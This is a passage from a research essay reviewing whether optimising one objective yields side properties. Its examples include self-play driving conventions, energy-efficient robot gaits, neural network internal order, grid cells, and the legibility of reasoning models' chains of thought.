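The sum covers every available action a. Suppose the human model keeps right 99% of the time. If the trained network does the same, the penalty is zero. If it keeps left 99% of the time, the divergence is about 4.5, and with λ = 0.075, the value Cornelisse and colleagues use, the penalty is about 0.34. Both habits earn the same reward when the network trains with copies of itself, so the penalty makes training favour keeping right.

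The penalty also acts early, while the network's preference is still weak. At p = 0.48, the reward alone pushes the network towards the left, but the penalty pushes it towards the right about twice as strongly, so training ends on the human side of the road. A small λ is enough, and it still lets the network depart from the human model where doing so clearly earns more reward.

An anchor to human examples makes human conduct part of the objective, just as Damani and colleagues made calibration part of theirs by adding a confidence term. Success with an anchor shows that designers can specify social fit through examples, but it doesn't show that training a system only to arrive safely would produce social fit.

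### What GIGAFLOW's reward contained

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) make the strongest claim that optimising one objective yields other desirable properties, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and trained a network on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. The network controlled cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 in one simulated world. The team used no recordings of human driving and report that "naturalistic" driving emerged from self-play with a "minimalistic" reward.

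In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues objected that GIGAFLOW had needed nine individually tuned reward terms and several kinds of randomised conditions. The GIGAFLOW paper mostly supports this objection. Its main text describes eight terms. Four reward reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the centre of the lane and staying in line with it. The other four penalise running red lights, running stop signs, and exceeding limits on acceleration and on jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). "Tuned" is less accurate, because GIGAFLOW draws the weight of each term at random for every road user, so the designers had to choose how to draw the weights rather than set a single value for each. Sisask and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the system, found the paper's statements about stop signs contradictory.

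Even so, this objective covered a good deal of the cars' conduct. Rewarding a car for lining up with its lane discourages it from travelling backwards or on the wrong side. Under the random weights, a few cars would drive against traffic, which suggests that the reward terms, and not self-play alone, kept the others from doing so. The lane terms probably also determined which side of the road the cars drove on. GIGAFLOW's training maps included flipped and reflected versions, and the network later did well on recorded scenes from both left-driving and right-driving places.

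Other behaviour did emerge without its own term in the score. Cars learned to take turns when two lanes merged, to get through crowded roundabouts and to turn across oncoming traffic. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a road. After a billion training steps, only the cars already near the open lane got through, and after a hundred billion they all did. A car stuck behind the accident can't reach its goal, so cars had to find some way of merging to score well.

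The random weights also gave each car varied partners, as fictitious co-play does. Some partners drove cautiously and others ran red lights, and no car could observe another's weights. A network trained in such traffic can't rely on other cars behaving as it would.

None of this tested the network with people. On the two benchmarks built from real recordings, the other cars follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap from the one ahead, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe these results as driving "amidst human drivers". On one of the benchmarks, the cars do follow the routes that people took. The paper's most striking figure, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the network, with weights that put safety first. The simulated pedestrians are another limitation. *SHRED*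 (2026) points out that they move according to the same steering model as the cars. *SHRED* also avoids human recordings, but it gives pedestrians, cyclists and cars separate rewards and ways of moving.

### Avoiding a crash and knowing who goes first

Sisask and colleagues trained cars with a reward similar to GIGAFLOW's, but without a term for stop lines, and tested separately which traffic rules the cars followed. In 127 of 128 scenes where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes before turning, though for left turns it often did so only one to three seconds before. Waypoints on the legal route and the reward for lane position may explain much of this behaviour.

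They also set up 63 scenes in which one car approached a junction on the main road and another came from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, even though the rule gives it priority. This resembles the left-or-right problem, because one car must wait to avoid a crash, but the reward is the same whichever one waits.

The cars treated pedestrians in a similar way. When someone was walking over a crossing, the car stopped 14% of the time, passed behind them 71% of the time, and drove across in front of them the remaining 15% of the time. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision as well as stopping does, but it might be unpleasant for the pedestrian.

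On one set of test routes, the cars drove among vehicles controlled by simple rules. Sometimes a trained car pulled out to overtake in front of an oncoming vehicle. Both braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their cars rely too heavily on the cooperation of others.

### Half an hour of human driving

*SPACeR* anchors self-play to a large model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to know how little human driving would be enough for an anchor. They trained cars for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Some cars had no anchor, and others had one fitted to between ten minutes and 30 hours of human driving in cars belonging to Waymo, a robotaxi company.

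For the main test, they put one trained car into each of 10,000 recorded scenes and replayed everyone else's movements. They counted a collision as the trained car's fault if the car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The score is the share of these scenes in which the trained car reached its goal without leaving the road or having any collision, whoever was at fault. The table also shows how often cars collided when copies of the trained system drove all of them.

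| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | All collisions with replayed traffic | Off-road with replayed traffic | Score with replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
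| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.976 |

Training with half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. It also cut collisions among copies from 1.0% to 0.2%, so part of the improvement may come from more careful driving in general. In the road game, by contrast, the two networks do equally well with copies and differ only among people. Imitation alone did worse. A leading imitation model, trained on 52 days of recordings, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, and when it controlled every car, 6.1% of them collided. The half-hour anchor on its own succeeded in only 37% of the replayed scenes, so most of the skill seems to have come from self-play.

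The anchored cars also drove differently. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for cars without an anchor. In the researchers' videos, they kept longer gaps and waited at junctions more often. Their at-fault collisions were less violent as well. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, enough to make serious injury much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. (The exact figures may contain an error, because the average reported for cars without an anchor is too low to fit this breakdown.)

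With half an hour of human driving, the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The simple sum of this rate and the at-fault collision rate fell from 2.7% to 2.1%, a much smaller improvement than the headline figure suggests. The score, which also counts collisions that other vehicles caused, hardly changed (0.967 and 0.968). The weak anchor is a likely cause of the increase in leaving the road, since that rate fell slightly when the anchor had more data. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's 2024 experiment, anchoring also reduced collisions with replayed traffic, from 27.3% to 14.65%, while the rate of leaving the road rose from 7.0% to 9.25%.

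Human data also influenced the cars without an anchor. Each started where a real road user had been, with that road user's final position as its goal. A car that starts in the right-hand lane, with a goal further along it, doesn't need to learn which side people drive on. The comparison therefore measures what the anchor adds to that information. Self-play from random positions might have produced stranger conventions.

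Training on more varied roads also made unanchored cars safer. Their collisions with replayed traffic fell from 25.2% to about 2% when Cornelisse and colleagues increased the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000. Much of what looks like poor social fit in a badly trained car may therefore be poor driving. After training on all 50,000 scenes, unanchored cars still collided about 1.5 percentage points more often among replayed drivers than among copies of themselves. For anchored cars, the difference was about 0.2 points. The difference between driving among replayed drivers and among copies is better evidence about conventions than the total number of collisions.

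### What simulated traffic can test

A replayed driver follows the recorded path whatever happens, so if a trained car brakes to let someone pass, the vehicle behind may hit it. Half an hour of human driving raised collisions in which the trained car wasn't at fault (all collisions minus the at-fault ones in the table) from 0.6% to 1.3%. Slower cars spend longer in the scene and have more chances of being hit by traffic that can't brake, so this increase may not be a good guide to how they would do on a real road.

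A car can also achieve a low collision rate in replayed traffic by learning to drive around people who never respond. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some cars directly against replayed traffic, and these caused collisions there in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, a lower rate than any of the anchored cars. When copies of these cars drove together, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

The researchers ran a further test on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, using both replayed drivers and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives the results for cars trained on 50,000 scenes.

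| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, reacting traffic | Score, replayed traffic | Score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 0.908 | 0.893 |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.931 | 0.890 |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.935 | 0.890 |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 0.949 | 0.908 |

When the other cars react, the advantage of half an hour of human driving shrinks to one percentage point in at-fault collisions, and the overall score doesn't improve. With three hours, the difference in collisions is within the margin of error. Part of the benefit in the main test may depend on the other cars being unable to get out of the way. But the reacting cars are also poor substitutes for people, because they stay in the middle of their lane and respond mainly to the vehicle ahead. They can't wave another driver through or misjudge a gap.

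Simulation is much better at detecting a convention that only copies of the same network share. Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds and paired each with the others. At the checkpoint with the highest success rate in Singapore, the networks succeeded 94.3% of the time both with copies of themselves and with each other. Their success rate with each other would have been far lower if some had learned to keep left and others right. The agreement is unsurprising because all five had the same anchor and map, and independent networks can still share a habit that people don't have.

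Researchers also measure how closely simulated cars match the speeds, distances and positions in recorded traffic. On Waymo's realism score, half an hour of human driving data raised Cornelisse and colleagues' result from 0.680 to 0.725. The imitation model scored 0.755 but crashed more often, so a car can resemble human drivers more closely without driving better among them. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62. Wang and colleagues found that cars holding a constant velocity scored 0.61 in Singapore, while recorded human driving scored 0.86. They warn against comparing scores between cities, but 0.62 is weak evidence that GIGAFLOW's driving is "naturalistic".

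The score can't directly assess horns, signals or courtesy gestures, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map doesn't capture local driving customs. These driving experiments also can't show how people would adapt, because none of them put a person in the traffic. Human drivers might learn to give a pushy car more room, which would reduce its collisions but make everyone else's journey worse. In the Overcooked studies, by contrast, people played alongside the agents, and in the later study they said which partner they preferred.

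## Training experiments: natural movement and orderly internal structure

Whether a car's driving suits other people depends partly on those people, whereas a robot crossing an empty field has to deal only with its own body and the ground. If optimising for function produces good form anywhere, it should do so in this kind of movement, because animals move gracefully without anyone having specified how.

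### Gaits and energy

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated bodies on courses full of gaps, hurdles and walls. The reward was mainly for forward speed, with a few small terms such as a penalty for effort. The bodies learned to run, jump and crouch. The reward had no terms for these movements, but the courses required them. The simulated human also flailed its arms as it ran, which hardly slowed it down.

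Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested what happens when wasted movement costs more. They trained a 12-kilogram, four-legged robot in simulation, with this reward at each time step:

R = 20·v₀ − 20·|v − v₀| − 0.04·P

Here v₀ is the target speed, v is the actual speed, and P is the power used by the robot's 12 motors, calculated as each joint's turning force times its speed. The first term is a bonus for staying upright, and smaller penalties discourage drifting sideways and turning. A robot that stands still scores zero, because the bonus and the speed penalty cancel out and motionless joints use no power on this measure. A robot that moves at the target speed scores the full bonus minus the energy penalty. In training, the robot first learned to stand still and only later to move.

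The formula doesn't mention feet or rhythm, but a different gait appeared at each of three target speeds.

| Target speed | Gait | How the feet land |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | One at a time |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | In diagonal pairs |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | All four at about the same time |

The same gaits appeared when Fu and colleagues transferred the networks to a real robot. They explain the pattern by showing that each gait uses the least energy only within a certain range of speeds, as earlier research had found in horses. In simulation, the learned walk used 65% less energy per metre than a conventional controller with a preprogrammed walk, the learned trot used 47% less than a preprogrammed one, and the bounce saved only 3%.

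Engineers often add separate penalties for foot slip, fast joint movement, large forces and abrupt commands. The reward included none of these, but its single penalty for energy use reduced all four during training.

The evidence that the gaits are natural is weaker. Fu and colleagues compare the robot with animals using the Froude number, v²/gh, where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. The robot's values (0.059, 0.316 and 1.110) are very close to those at which sheep change gait (0.05, 0.30 and 1.10), but the researchers chose the speeds, and the Froude number otherwise depends only on leg length. The gait that appeared at each speed is more informative. Walking and trotting match what animals do, but the fastest gait is a poorer match. The robot galloped for a few seconds and then settled into bouncing, landing on all four feet at once, whereas horses and sheep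 at that speed gallop or canter.

Fu and colleagues also removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. Without the energy penalty, the robot tapped its feet rapidly, which could burn out a real robot's motors. With the energy penalty but perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. The successful runs used slightly bumpy ground, which made the robot lift its feet higher.

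For rougher conditions, the researchers trained with sharper bumps and a wider range of loads and friction. On rocks and loose planks, the real robot then had no steady rhythm and placed its feet as the obstacles required. Animals do much the same on difficult terrain. A regular gait evidently saves energy on easy ground, and nothing in the reward favours keeping it elsewhere.

### How much to charge

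Fu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three speeds. Their first attempt at a single network for all speeds produced only walking and trotting, so they had it imitate the separate networks early in training, which solved the problem. Liang, Sun and colleagues found a simpler solution in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024). They penalised energy per unit of distance instead of per unit of time, so that the same penalty weight worked at different speeds. They also counted the motors' braking effort, because braking doesn't recharge the battery.

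With a weight of zero on the energy term, the robot bounced at every speed. With a weight of 1, it placed its feet one at a time below about 0.4 m/s, walked in diagonal pairs up to about 1.1 m/s, and then trotted. Above about 1.7 m/s, it trotted with all four feet briefly off the ground. With a weight of 1.5, the robot stopped moving when the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 m/s.

The energy term alone wasn't enough to produce good behaviour. Liang and colleagues also penalised jerky commands, a tilted body and limbs that hit the ground, although none of these terms specified a gait. When tested on following a semicircle, the robot trained with an energy weight of 1 strayed from the path more slowly than the one trained with a weight of zero, so saving energy also made its steering more accurate.

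Penalising energy use led to bouncing at high speed in one study's robot and eliminated bouncing in the other's. The robots and the rest of the rewards differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that an energy penalty doesn't determine a unique natural gait.

### A second objective or a better statement of the first

If the job is to get a real robot across a field, a robot that taps its feet until its motors burn out has failed. In that case, a reward for speed alone described the job poorly, and the energy term only adds something the designers wanted all along. But at a weight of 1.5, the energy term prevented the robot from reaching the goal. A fuller description of the goal shouldn't do that, so at that weight saving energy had become a competing goal.

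A natural gait is a side property, because neither the speed term nor the energy term specifies one. The experiments therefore support the idea that optimising an objective can also produce a natural gait, but only if the objective rewards economical movement. A designer who rewards only speed should expect tapping or bouncing instead.

Designers can also specify natural movement through examples. In 2022, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues rewarded a four-legged robot for resembling a few seconds of recorded movement from a German shepherd. The robot's gaits looked natural and used little energy. The reward didn't specify low energy use, which probably came from imitating the dog. The dataset was small, like the half-hour of human driving that changed how simulated cars behaved.

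All these robots had four legs. For two-legged movement, Fu and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Srinivasan and Ruina minimised the energy used by a simple mathematical model, a point of mass on weightless legs. The gaits that used the least energy included walking and running. The model had no arms, so it can't show whether penalising energy use would stop a humanoid from flailing its arms.

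### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the similar hope that a network with excellent outputs must also be well organised internally. People usually judge a network by its outputs, but this paper studies networks small enough to inspect completely.

Their examples come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more favourites, which the software mutated and combined to make the next 15. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Researchers can record a single neuron's activity at every position and plot it as another picture, which shows what the neuron does.

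Picbreeder's visitors bred images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into an ordinary layered one that performs the same calculation. They replaced its weights (the adjustable numbers on its connections) with random ones and used gradient descent, the standard training method, to make it reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its image looked identical to the original.

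The networks that produced them are very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the picture match only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because it handles one idea, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with each other.

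They then varied one weight at a time. In the bred skull, one weight changes how wide the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the bred apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing one weight mostly distorts the whole picture. The disorder might have been an illusion caused by looking at single neurons, so the researchers also examined combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and it also did when they used a more common type of neuron.

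This is a very pure case of underspecification, since both networks give almost the same output for every possible input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but different under intervention. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to change the network, for example to teach it to draw other faces. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) claims in its title that orderly networks better retain what they have learned, but it also takes its orderly examples from Picbreeder.

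The comparison covers three pictures out of the thousands that visitors found, and Kumar and colleagues judged by eye how orderly the networks were. It also can't isolate the cause of that order, because the bred networks started small and grew, had no fixed target, and were chosen by people in every generation. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between about the 20th and 36th steps of breeding, long before any of them looked like a skull, so the skull inherited its symmetry.

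An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley provides a partial test. They ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human visitors, using existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. The algorithm alone evidently doesn't explain the order, but the experiment both removed the visitors and added a target, so either change could account for the difference. People tend to like symmetry, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so the visitors' taste may explain much of the order.

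Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. They found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. We can't infer much about internal order from either result, since the skull experiment shows that outputs are a poor guide to it.

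Studies of the internal structure of language models give mixed results. Kumar and colleagues cite one which found that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. By contrast, IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, reports that researchers found language models that represent the days of the week as a circle. A circle suits a sequence that repeats every seven days, and no one had to specify it.

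### Constraints that make networks more orderly

Two follow-up studies tried to get orderly networks from gradient descent. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the bred network's pattern of connections, randomised the remaining weights and trained it again. Some of its neurons became symmetrical, but this result was fragile. In Kumar and colleagues' earlier experiment, training on the bred network's original sparse wiring had failed even to reproduce the skull.

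Do and colleagues then started with a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed much clearer symmetry. To measure order, the researchers changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score was the share of weights for which it did. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while the new method always scored above zero, so the result depended on which connections remained as well as how many. The best number of layers was different for each picture.

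The score is an imperfect measure of order, because a weight that has almost no effect would pass the test as easily as one that neatly controls the mouth. Do and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the score agrees with what they see in the networks.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, left the wiring alone and added a cost. Lehman and Stanley worked on both this study and the original skull paper. During training, a second network tries to compress each neuron's activity over all 65,536 pixels into two numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network minimises

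pixel error + 0.1 × reconstruction error

The second term favours regular patterns because they are easier to reconstruct. The researchers rescale every pattern first, since the network could otherwise reduce the error just by making its activity weaker. The compressor learns only from the parts of each pattern that it already reconstructs best. If it learned from everything, it might adapt to the irregular parts, and the second term would then push the main network less strongly to make them regular.

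Networks trained by gradient descent to draw the butterfly had noticeably more symmetrical neurons when this penalty was added. The penalty didn't have this effect from every random starting point, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. But the result shows that gradient descent with a fixed target can produce a more orderly network if disorder is penalised.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a numerical result. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to divide in clock arithmetic with 97 hours, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such networks typically learn the training problems quickly but fail on the others until much later, when their accuracy suddenly rises, which is called grokking. In one run, the network learned its training problems within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000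 to solve the rest.

The table shows how long this took with weight decay, a common method that keeps shrinking the weights, and with the most successful of four versions of the compression penalty. Each row covers eight random starting points.

| Costs added | Median steps to 99% accuracy on unseen problems | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
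| Compression | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| Both | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

Every network without an added penalty eventually succeeded, so the penalties affected how quickly networks succeeded, not whether they could. Speed here is measured in training steps, and each step with a compressor requires more computing. A badly chosen penalty can also hinder learning. With another version of the compression penalty, used without weight decay, networks succeeded from only one starting point in eight.

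### Paying for connections

Clune had found a similar effect more than a decade earlier. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), he, Mouret and Lipson evolved small networks to detect whether a simple artificial retina showed an object on both the left and the right. An engineer would probably use one module for each side and combine their outputs. Networks selected only for correct answers almost always became tangled. When the researchers also selected for shorter connections, most networks became modular, and many split the task into left and right. They also performed slightly better and adapted faster to new tasks.

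This closely parallels energy use in walking. Neither a score for correct answers nor a score for speed penalises waste, so a tangled network can score as well as a tidy one, and a tapping robot as well as a trotting one. In both cases, a penalty on resource use favours the desired form without specifying it, because that form happens to use less of the resource. In terms of the budget model, the penalty makes resource use count towards the score.

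The parallel is limited by the structure of the task. Left and right were independent in this task until the last step, so a modular network needed fewer long connections. In a task whose parts all depend on each other, the same penalty on connections might produce a smaller network that still isn't modular.

### Grid cells

The dispute over grid cells shows how easily researchers can credit an objective with results that other design choices produced. Grid cells are neurons in rats and other mammals. Each one fires when the animal is at any of a set of places that form a regular triangular grid, and many neuroscientists think this helps the animal keep track of its position.

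In 2018, Banino, Barry and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out where a simulated rat was from its speed and direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns similar to those in the brain. In this experiment, learning to navigate wasn't enough to produce the grids on its own. They appeared only when the researchers also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

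In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete examined the wider claim by training more than 11,000 networks on similar navigation tasks with different design choices. Most learned to track position, but only a small fraction developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how the researchers encoded the correct position that the networks were trained to report. With simple coordinates, the networks navigated well without grids. Grids appeared when the code had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and the width the researchers chose for this pattern also set the grid's spacing.

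Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues replied that their theory had already identified the conditions under which grids appear, including this kind of code and non-negative activity. They argue that neuroscientists can use the dependence on design choices to learn which constraints may shape the brain. The two sides disagree about whether those choices are biologically realistic, but they agree that a network can learn to navigate without developing grid cells.

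### How much the costs explain

The best evidence for the role of penalties and constraints comes from training the same system with and without them. In the systems described here, removing the energy penalty changed the gait, removing the connection-length penalty changed the modularity, and removing dropout changed the grids, while the main task stayed the same. Two research groups independently found the effect in four-legged walking, and the gaits worked on real robots.

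A penalty is not always sufficient or necessary. The energy penalty failed on perfectly flat ground, and grid cells depended on the position code as well as on dropout. The division networks eventually solved the unseen problems without an explicit penalty.

One possible explanation is that an inductive bias towards simple solutions acts like a hidden cost. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a mathematical theory of this preference. For an idealised learner that has seen n examples, a solution's total cost is approximately

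n·ℓ + λ·ln n

where ℓ is its average loss on the examples and λ measures its complexity. The learner favours the solution with the lower total. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ that is higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, its accuracy saves 10 units and its complexity costs 69, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 92, and the preference reverses.

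The theory describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about cases in which the simple solution has bad values. The trained skull shows that any hidden preference for simplicity was too weak, or of the wrong kind, to produce symmetry inside that network.

The researchers also chose their penalties knowing what result they wanted, which limits the conclusion. Sheppard and colleagues found their settings by trial and error. Penalising patterns that are hard to compress comes close to specifying regularity directly, much as rewarding consistent language specifies part of readability. An energy penalty gives more convincing evidence because a robot has to save energy whatever its gait looks like.

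## Comparisons across finished models

Researchers can train a small robot or an image-generating network dozens of times, changing one term of the objective each time. Doing this with the largest language models would cost far too much, and people outside the companies that build them usually can't retrain them at all. But they can measure the main skill and a side property in many existing models and check whether the two rise together.

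Studies that compare finished models usually report a correlation between skill and the property of interest. It ranges from 1, when the more skilled models always have more of the property, through 0, when skill doesn't help predict it, to −1, when the more skilled models always have less. These comparisons are easy to make, but the correlation is hard to interpret because finished models differ in so much besides skill. A positive correlation could mean that training for skill produced the property, or that the richest developers paid for both.

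### Models with the same score

In the simplest comparison of this kind, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the standard test could therefore differ by several points on the pixelated one. Standard accuracy did not reliably predict which networks would do better on pixelated photographs, although it varied so little that a weak relationship would have been hard to detect.

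D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but some relied on gender much more than others. The researchers tested how strongly each version associated particular jobs with men or women, and compared this with the actual share of women in those jobs. That correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

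The study also included BiT, a larger image classifier first trained on a much bigger collection of images. It scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones. BiT was more accurate and far more robust than the smaller network, but it was both larger and trained on more data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and data on robustness. Among copies of the same type of network, accuracy had no clear link with performance on pixelated or otherwise degraded photographs, although the more accurate copies of BiT tended to do better (a correlation of 0.47) on another test, which showed familiar objects in varied settings.

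### Reasoning that helps a weaker model

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of legibility. It covers 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available reasoning models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests.

Their measure, transfer utility, is how much a chain of thought helps a weaker model. The researchers cut each chain at many points, give the opening part to a small model, and let it continue and answer. The main score is the small model's average accuracy over all the cuts. If it gets 40% of answers right from cuts in the first half of the chains and 90% from cuts in the second half, the score is 65%. A chain that skips steps gives the small model less to work with. The researchers used only problems that all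 12 models had solved, so that a low score would not simply reflect wrong reasoning.

Accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39 across models and problem sets, and −0.37 after the researchers allowed for chain length. They conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, although their own rankings are more mixed.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
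|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

GPT-OSS-120B, which ranks first in accuracy and 11th in transfer utility, fits the conclusion, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranks third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, does not. The correlation between the two rankings in the table is about −0.17, or about +0.27 without the two GPT-OSS models, both from OpenAI. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

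The reported margin of error for the −0.39, from −0.42 to −0.36, is therefore misleading. It is probably narrow because the researchers measured these particular models on many chains, but it can't account for the uncertainty in generalising from 12 models to all reasoning models. Even if the 12 models' results on the three sets of problems counted as 36 independent observations, the margin would run from about −0.64 to −0.07.

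The table shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee reasoning that a weaker model can use, which agrees with what Yu and colleagues found when they trained small models themselves. But it is poor evidence that accuracy reduces transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS-120B's low rank to condensed reasoning, which a developer might train for to save computing time, whatever the model's accuracy.

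The measure seems useful, at least for mathematics. The researchers planted errors in some of the chains and asked a small model which ones were wrong. When the small model flagged a chain as wrong, it was more often right if the chain came from a model with higher transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.90). On science questions the link disappeared once they controlled for length, probably because checking those answers requires facts a small model lacks. They did not test human readers.

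### Nonsense that the model seems to need

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on difficult science questions. The chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often drifted into meaningless phrases, random words and foreign characters, but the models wrote their final answers in clear prose. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same starting model as R1 and R1-Zero but isn't a reasoning model, almost never produced such text. RL is therefore a likely cause of the illegibility in the DeepSeek models, even though DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language.

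To test whether QwQ's illegible reasoning mattered, Jose cut the reasoning off where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%. In another test, QwQ answered each question 100 times, allowing a comparison of legible and illegible attempts at the same question. Legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation between legibility and success was close to zero (0.061).

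These results are compatible because they measure different things. Cutting the chain removes everything after a certain point, including any useful steps among the nonsense, so the model has to answer with its reasoning unfinished. The fall in accuracy shows that the model needed to keep reasoning, but not that the reasoning had to be illegible. The repeated attempts suggest that illegible reasoning succeeds about as often as legible reasoning.

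Illegibility increased with difficulty, so comparing across different questions would have linked illegible reasoning to wrong answers even if it did no harm. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. The result comes from one model, however, and an average near zero is compatible with illegible reasoning helping on some questions.

Training could produce illegible text even if illegibility itself has no advantage. RL reinforces whole responses, so a strange habit could spread by accident. Some tokens that mean nothing to a reader might also help the model, for instance by giving it more steps of internal calculation before it answers. If either explanation is right, training a model to write legibly should reduce its accuracy only slightly.

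The Claude models are the best evidence for this, since Jose found their reasoning much more legible and they were among the strongest models in the comparison. But the reason is unclear. Anthropic may have used less RL on long reasoning than other developers did, and the Claude models gained less than the others from writing out their reasoning. Or Anthropic may have trained them in a way that kept the text clear, as Qwen3's developers tried to do by training it on clean examples of reasoning both before and after a stage of RL. If Anthropic used less RL, the Claude models would show only that weaker optimisation pressure does less damage to legibility. If its training kept the text clear, they would show that strong pressure is compatible with readable text, which would be much more encouraging.

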